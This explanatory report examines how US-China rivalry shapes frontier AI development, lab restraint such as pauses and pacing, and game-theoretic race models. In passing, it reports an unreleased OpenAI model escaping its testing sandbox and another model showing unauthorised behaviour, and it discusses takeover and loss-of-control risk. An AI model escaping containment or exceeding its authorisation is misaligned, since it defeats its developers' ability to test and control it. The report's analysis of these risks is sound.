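# How great-power competition affects the pace of frontier AI development and the cost of restraint

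## The two countries, the companies and what restraint means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The United States and China are the two countries whose companies do this work on a large scale, and politicians in both treat it as a contest. During 2026, several leading American companies slowed parts of their work for safety reasons, while American officials continued to describe AI as a race the country had to win. People who study AI policy disagree about how much this rivalry speeds up development and how much it adds to the disadvantages of caution.

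A developer, also called a lab, makes a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to fit a very large amount of text and other data. Further training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to sell access to it, publish it or keep it in-house. Every stage uses compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Labs never have enough compute, so serving customers leaves less for experiments on the next model.

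### Who builds frontier AI

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), a commentary, describes the American frontier at the end of 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). It also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American model makers. Newsday was referring to the same three leaders when it explained the phrase "frontier labs" to its readers in June.

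China's field is more crowded. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Gul counts these three as minor players beside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, which all maintain their own model families. Gul also notes that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The Chinese companies earn far less than their American rivals. An Epoch AI report listed in the group's *Leading AI companies* put the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

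Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model. The leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed and sell access. In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compared a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to a meal that comes with the recipe. He said some American companies quietly run Chinese open models, despite their discomfort, because these cost about 5% as much. The German broadcaster DW links the Chinese approach to American limits on chip sales and puts China only a few months behind, though Edelman said estimates of the lead range from three to eighteen months.

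### Why governments care

The economic argument is that AI will raise output across the whole economy, as computers and the internet did. President Trump has said that AI may prove bigger than the internet. Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at Brookings, cited estimates on a podcast that American companies would spend at least a trillion dollars on data centres and other computing in 2027. He said that China's government wants AI used in factories, schools, hospitals, drug discovery and public services.

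The military argument has become more concrete. In May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws also matters militarily, since a model that can repair a power company's code can also help an attacker break into it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems because they see these systems as vital to their security.

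Together, these arguments make AI a question of national rank. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that "will shape the global balance of power for decades". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the United States cannot lose the "AI arms race" to China. China's State Council had already called AI a new focus of international competition in 2017.

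China's national AI plan of July 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to pause their most ambitious training for at least six months. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value, according to Gul. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, when Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the American lead was almost gone. At the end of that month more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.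 OpenAI paused frontier training in August. In September the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, and Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), and he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. That month the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027.

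### Forms of restraint

Restraint is any choice by a developer or a state to build or release AI more slowly or more cautiously than it could. Some of these choices are much more consequential than others.

A developer can test a model for longer before release, or let outsiders test it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to what he calls embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organisation with the ongoing access that an employee would have. The team checks finished models, the training process and whether the company is keeping its promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares this arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. It need not delay a release unless the evaluators find a problem.

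Withholding a model goes further. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. A lab that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally, including for research on the next model. Anthropic is experimenting with a limit on that use. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei presents the wait as a small first step against full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

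A lab can also spend less of its compute on capability research, the experiments that aim to make models stronger. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then shift compute away from capability research. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The company would still have a use for its chips, and more of them would earn money. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little on its own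 to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". This conditional promise requires nothing of the company until the condition is met, and the parenthesis includes no test for deciding when that has happened.

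A full pause means halting the work itself for a time. The 2023 letter asked the whole industry to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading lab complied. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. The pauses of 2026 have been narrower. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a model during testing. Lotz dates OpenAI's delay to September, but Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, and Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, also covered the slowdown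 in August. Anthropic's delay in November applied only to the pre-training of its next model, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it.

Most of the companies' own proposals are for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Writers define the idea differently. Amodei means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, mean control over when AI systems above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction, which sounds much more like a job for a government. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, prefers the term "capability restraint" and defines it as whether "we" are able to steer and hold back AI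 development when safety requires it. By that definition, capability restraint could be missing even if many people wanted to slow down.

### What restraint costs, and who pays

The cost of restraint is what a party loses by holding back. These losses are commercial, strategic and political, and they fall on different people.

The commercial cost falls on the developer. A company that delays a model gives up revenue and risks losing customers to whichever competitor ships first. Researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may also leave. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also argues that caution recovers some of the loss, because many recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices, and rival companies took an interest in those practices once candidates told them so. Amodei runs Anthropic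 and so has an interest in making this claim, but it is a reason to count the benefits of caution against its commercial cost.

The strategic harm from restraint is that the whole country loses ground to a foreign rival. Amodei has this in mind when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". One company's delay need not do the country much harm. With three American labs near the frontier, if one pauses and the other two carry on, the national lead stays about the same. The harm becomes serious when all three slow down together and China does not. But each lab's commercial losses shrink when its competitors wait too, so a pact among American labs could do little damage to each lab's business while seriously weakening the country's position against China.

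Politically, a developer that shows restraint risks losing official favour. A government can punish a company by withdrawing contracts, imposing hostile regulation or attacking it publicly, and the classified-network agreements gave eight companies more to lose. Politicians face a similar risk, since an opponent can accuse them of handing the lead to China. Political room is the range of cautious steps that a developer or government can take without prohibitive punishment of this kind. An episode from May 2026 suggests where its limits may lie. Trump called off a signing ceremony for an executive order that asked labs only for voluntary cooperation, because he disliked an earlier version of the text. In remarks carried by Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead". He later signed the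 order without a ceremony. The September Accord was also voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Such steps evidently fell within the political room available in Washington that autumn, but it is much less clear whether a binding speed limit would have.

The central question is whether great-power rivalry, and what leaders say about it, raises the cost of restraint, or whether leaders are only describing a cost that would exist anyway. Edelman leans towards a third possibility for the United States, that talk of a race is mostly "a rationalization of policy" that officials offer after deciding on other grounds. He thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into policy in China.

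Whether leaders' words add to the cost of restraint or only describe it may well depend on the kind of cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry, so much of the commercial cost has nothing to do with China. The strategic cost depends on what Chinese developers can do, which a speech in Washington does not directly change. A president's words could plausibly create political cost, because the president has a large say over contracts, orders and regulators. If the words do add to the cost, a president could lower it by talking differently. If they only describe it, softer language would not give developers more time for safety work, and people who want that time need a longer lead or an agreement that each country can check.

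## Why rivals speed up: models of a race

How much a lab or country loses by holding back depends partly on what its rival does. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on the choices of others. They have used it to work out when rivals will race towards advanced AI even though all of them would prefer a slower pace. They start with assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how much winning is worth, then calculate how fast self-interested players would go.

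### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide once, without a binding agreement, whether to race or hold back. Suppose each player gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player then does better by racing whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. So both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

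*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models AI competition between two economies. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. In this model, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The formula has no term for disaster because Catalini and colleagues assume that governments worry more about a rival dominating them now than about losing control of AI later.

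Adding a risk of disaster can change the game. Suppose that if either player races, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and that a second racer adds no further danger. Every expected payoff except the one for mutual restraint then falls by 40%.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff without danger | Payoff with a 40% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
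| Race | Hold back | 4 | 2.4 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1.2 |
| Hold back | Race | 1 | 0.6 |

Racing alone now brings 2.4, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither player gains by racing while the other holds back. The game has become a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. With these numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in four, because racing alone is then worth less than mutual restraint.

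Mutual racing is still stable, though, because a player whose rival races faces the danger either way, and gets 1.2 by racing but 0.6 by holding back. The better choice therefore depends on how far the player trusts the rival to hold back. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, holding back is the better choice if the player thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the player only needs to think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back.

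*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But the same competition can be either game, depending on how dangerous the players think it is. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the prisoner's dilemma label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom.

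Some lab leaders have described stag-hunt preferences. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither man made a commitment. If they meant what they said, they keep racing because they doubt the others would stop, and better ways of checking on rivals could help. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, knowing that a rival had stopped would make racing more tempting.

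### Cutting corners to finish first

Developers in a race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and much of the later work extends its model. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a report in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each team then picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise, it ends in disaster for everyone. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team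 could gain by skipping precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team does not care who builds AI, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so suppose they all choose the same safety level, s. Each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

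- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because a project succeeds with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its project is now more likely to end in disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which means s × e/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives μ/(ne). Safety cannot exceed 1, so s = min(1, μ/(ne)), which matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues report. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

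With μ = e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is one half. Three teams each choose 1/3, and the chance rises to two thirds. Adding teams doesn't change what each one gains by reducing safety, but it shrinks the loss, because each team is less likely to win and only the winner's safety level matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety as the industry splits into more firms. It also finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

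Enmity (e) has just as strong an effect as the number of teams. If two teams with μ = 1 lower their enmity from 1 to 0.5, the formula gives full safety and no disaster. Leaders' words could matter here, because a speech that persuades a country that its rival's success would be a catastrophe raises e. The model shows what would follow from higher enmity, but it is not evidence that speeches have this effect.

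### Gan's three labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how many months a race saves, which Armstrong and colleagues cannot do because they do not model calendar time. Gan models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on reaching that endpoint.

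At full speed, a lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research, and 45% into serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so a lab needs four times the compute to make progress twice as fast. Better models also speed up research, so by the end of the period the same compute produces ten times as much progress as at the start.

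The danger at any moment follows this equation:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, speed is how fast F is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which builds up month by month. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

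Slowing down therefore means that the labs know more about safety when they reach each level, but also that they spend longer exposed to the danger at that level. In the baseline, the first effect is larger. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down. The case for pacing thus depends on extra months producing useful safety knowledge.

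Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they chose their pace together. The first is the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses, but a lab that speeds up counts only the threat to its own, which is a third of the industry's loss. The second is the contest for a commercial prize that only one lab can win, and that labs are more likely to win if they arrive early. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

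Gan then calculates how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period, before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, all the labs arrive together and none falls behind in the contest. The only loss from a month's delay is the wait, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing lab needs a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Waiting accounts for 0.0025 of that, the hazard externality for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075.

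The consequences are large:

| Conditions | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, hazard externality removed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality remains, contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63, so the contest explains 91% of the gap. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance from 75% to 33%, which leaves the contest to explain only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to any private gain from speed, including a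 better chance at the prize. When only one force is present, the labs spend very little on capability research.

The months in the table come from an arrival formula. With Gan's baseline numbers, a lab that spends a share x of its compute on capability research finishes in T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the square root of 0.5/0.25 is 1.414, and 2^(18/12) − 1 is 1.828. Their product is 2.586, so the right-hand side is 3.586, or 2^1.842. Arrival therefore takes 12 × 1.842 = 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the slower lab reaches the later stages with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

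The same formula gives a delay of a little over seven months for the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, compared with their own rough estimate of a year. A 69-month delay would require labs to stop almost all capability research, which goes far beyond the pacing that companies have proposed. Gan also considers rules that can delay arrival by at most 12 months. The best of these leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

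One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If a single lab cuts its research share to the 0.06% set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. That drop is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Higher safety spending also has a limited effect, because labs respond by racing harder. When every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan likewise expects the September Accord to leave the race as fast as before, because it sets no limit on speed.

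Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them scenario inputs. They are not forecasts. Gan also chose the strength of the contest, rather than measuring it, so that racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. The contest therefore had to account for whatever part of that 50% the other forces could not. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when it goes first, 20% when it goes second and 44% on average.

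Below a risk of about 12%, the calculation no longer works, because the cost of waiting and the hazard externality alone push labs past the 50% share, even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's figure. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers in the meantime. A lab that moved compute from research to paying customers would recover some of its losses, so restraint could cost less than Gan's numbers suggest. I would rely most on the comparison between a common rule and a lone pledge, since it depends less on who gets the blame for the race.

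### Rivals who can respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it, but in practice a lab can watch its rival and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a constant rate, g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

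A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, and two cutoffs decide what happens:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing instead of pacing lets both advance faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow by α − β for each unit of shared progress. When the danger is smaller than that extra growth, each firm would rather race alongside its rival than pace with it.
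- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. This is the stag hunt again.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a threshold that rises at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the threshold rises at 90% of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold.

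The first condition rules out pacing forever, but not more complicated arrangements that involve slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh show that these are ruled out too if firms also discount the future heavily enough, specifically if the discount rate plus the hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example above. Two firms that start level at the threshold will then race forever, whatever promises or threats they make.

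In the middle range, the threat of a race can lead both firms to hold back. Each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. So a government that says it will race if its rival does may be supporting restraint, provided it also makes clear that it will hold back if the rival does. A government that says it will race regardless removes its rival's reason to slow down.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leading firm slows down to let the follower catch up, and the follower runs at full speed until it does. American officials would be hard to persuade to accept this, because they want to keep their lead over China and the strategy would eliminate it. If safety is too far behind, however, the leader prefers to keep racing despite the danger.

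### What rivals know about each other

These models seem to disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capability makes pacing harder. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster:

| Case | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
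|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks with safety if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is. The last two columns show that learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk, depending on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

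*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this model to two states and allows for luck, so the state with the higher score does not always win. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small advantages are nearly decisive. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to help a state win, and public knowledge is safer because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less.

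In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms can keep new capabilities hidden until they deploy them. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unnoticed during the lag between development and deployment. If the lag is six months and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, the firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range of danger, pacing may survive only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, like those Amodei has promised, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

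Two assumptions explain the difference. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, then choose a safety level once and can't respond to the others' choices. They can use the information only to judge how tempting it is to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still react, so they can also use the information to punish cheating. The same model can therefore support both secrecy about how close the race is and openness about whether anyone is speeding up.

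The current situation between the United States and China is arguably close to the reverse. Public releases such as Kimi K3 show how small the gap has become, but neither country can easily see what the other's labs are training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would make the other side's training even harder to see.

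However, better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot restart once they stop and do not know whether their rival is one that never stops. If firms learn of a rival's stop too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium. If trust is low, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can even prevent an early stop, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes sustainable again only when detection is fast enough.

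Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them forward together, so both the contest and the hazard externality disappear. Real openness falls well short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private. What they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

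### From companies to countries

Most of these results are about firms. Fudenberg and Koh say in footnotes to both papers that their models may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't develop the point. The mathematics would be the same, but whether governments face payoffs and choices similar to those of firms still needs checking.

Governments ought to take more of the danger into account than companies do. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm bankrupted by a disaster loses only its future profits, and they note that pacing would be easier if firms also considered losses to society. A government has more to lose because it is responsible for its whole population. But it may still ignore the harm to other countries, which would leave a hazard externality between states.

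But governments may care much more than labs about losing. A lab that comes second can still have a good business, whereas a state may see a rival's victory as a threat to its existence. In Armstrong's terms, that is a higher e. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China as states that speed up even while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the type of government may matter. In their model, which assumes that autocracies care less about disasters, a democracy chooses less safety when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy.

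Labs also compete within each country. The United States has three leading labs, and China has more. Washington could impose a common rule on the American labs, which might struggle to agree on one themselves without raising antitrust concerns, but nobody can impose one on both countries. An American rule would end much of the competition at home but leave Chinese developers, which Gan's paper does not include, free to continue. Gan's result for a lone restrained lab therefore does not imply that American restraint would achieve 27% of what a treaty would.

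The historical evidence only partly fits the models. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up, which supports the idea that a state that thinks it is behind will take risks. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. American officials learned that year that they had been wrong, but the buildup continued, and by 1965 the country had more than 1,000.

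The atomic bomb project followed a similar course. Fear of a German bomb drove it, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. In both cases the race outlasted the belief that had justified it, which is hard to explain with a model in which players respond only to their rival. This gives some support to Edelman's suspicion that race talk can serve policies officials want for other reasons.

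Finally, in most of these models the prize is the same for both players. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) identifies conditions under which self-interest leads states to pause. Results like these depend on what each government thinks it would lose by coming second. A government that wanted AI mainly for its factories and hospitals would have less to lose, and less reason to give up safety for speed, than one that expected the winner to dominate the world.

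## What China is aiming at

When Americans talk about an AI race with China, they often mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Most of what the Chinese government has published about AI focuses instead on using it in factories and hospitals. But several Chinese companies have openly said they want AGI, and the term entered China's national plan in March 2026.

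### What Beijing has put in writing

China's main AI policy is called "AI+". In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, told officials to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It wants the penetration rate of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These headline targets measure how widely people use AI, and none sets a capability level for China's best model.

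China's national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In Euclera's English translation, the plan promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other areas where China's supply chains are weak. High-performance chips come first among its AI research priorities. The plan also calls for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters, encourages work on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and promises "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

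Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls that last phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, though AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds one brief precedent, at a Politburo session in 2023. Both treat the word "exploring" as a sign of caution. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. But Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report on the draft, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* also points out that the plan lists general-purpose models separately, which makes "general-purpose AI" harder to defend as a translation. Beijing probably means something like AGI, but it has promised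 only to look for ways to get there, and the plan's sentence on it gives no date or budget.

Xi Jinping has sounded more competitive at home than in front of foreigners. According to a translated summary in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025 what China would have to do to "win superiority in the field of AI", including mastering high-end chips. He also wanted the work to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

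Xi's emphasis was different when he addressed foreign guests in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) compared AI development to a symphony of international cooperation, praised open source and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. He said that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he asked them to oppose countries that overstretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, almost certainly a complaint about American export controls. In the Chinese text, he closed by saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control.

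It is unclear how much weight to give China's official statements on AI safety. In the Politburo summary, "controllable" describes safe AI but also hardware and software that China can make without foreign help. The Five-Year Plan calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the only specific dangers *AI Safety in China* found in it were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Xi's July remark about loss of control is closer to what worries American labs, though he did not say what losing control would involve.

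China regulates AI more than the race argument implies. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, said that regulators had checked more than 700 models before release. He called the claim that China would speed ahead if America slowed down "complete BS". But the checks cover political messaging as well as safety. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, adds that they do not cover changes made after release, and that many Chinese labs lack the compute for extensive safety training. The Chinese government can therefore make companies wait, but it has not yet shown that it would do so because a model was becoming too capable.

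### Several races at once

Kyle Chan of Brookings has said on a podcast that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders believe AI is important but don't treat AGI as the goal. He set out the evidence to a House committee in April 2026, testifying that Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry are running several races, and that AGI is not the government's goal (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

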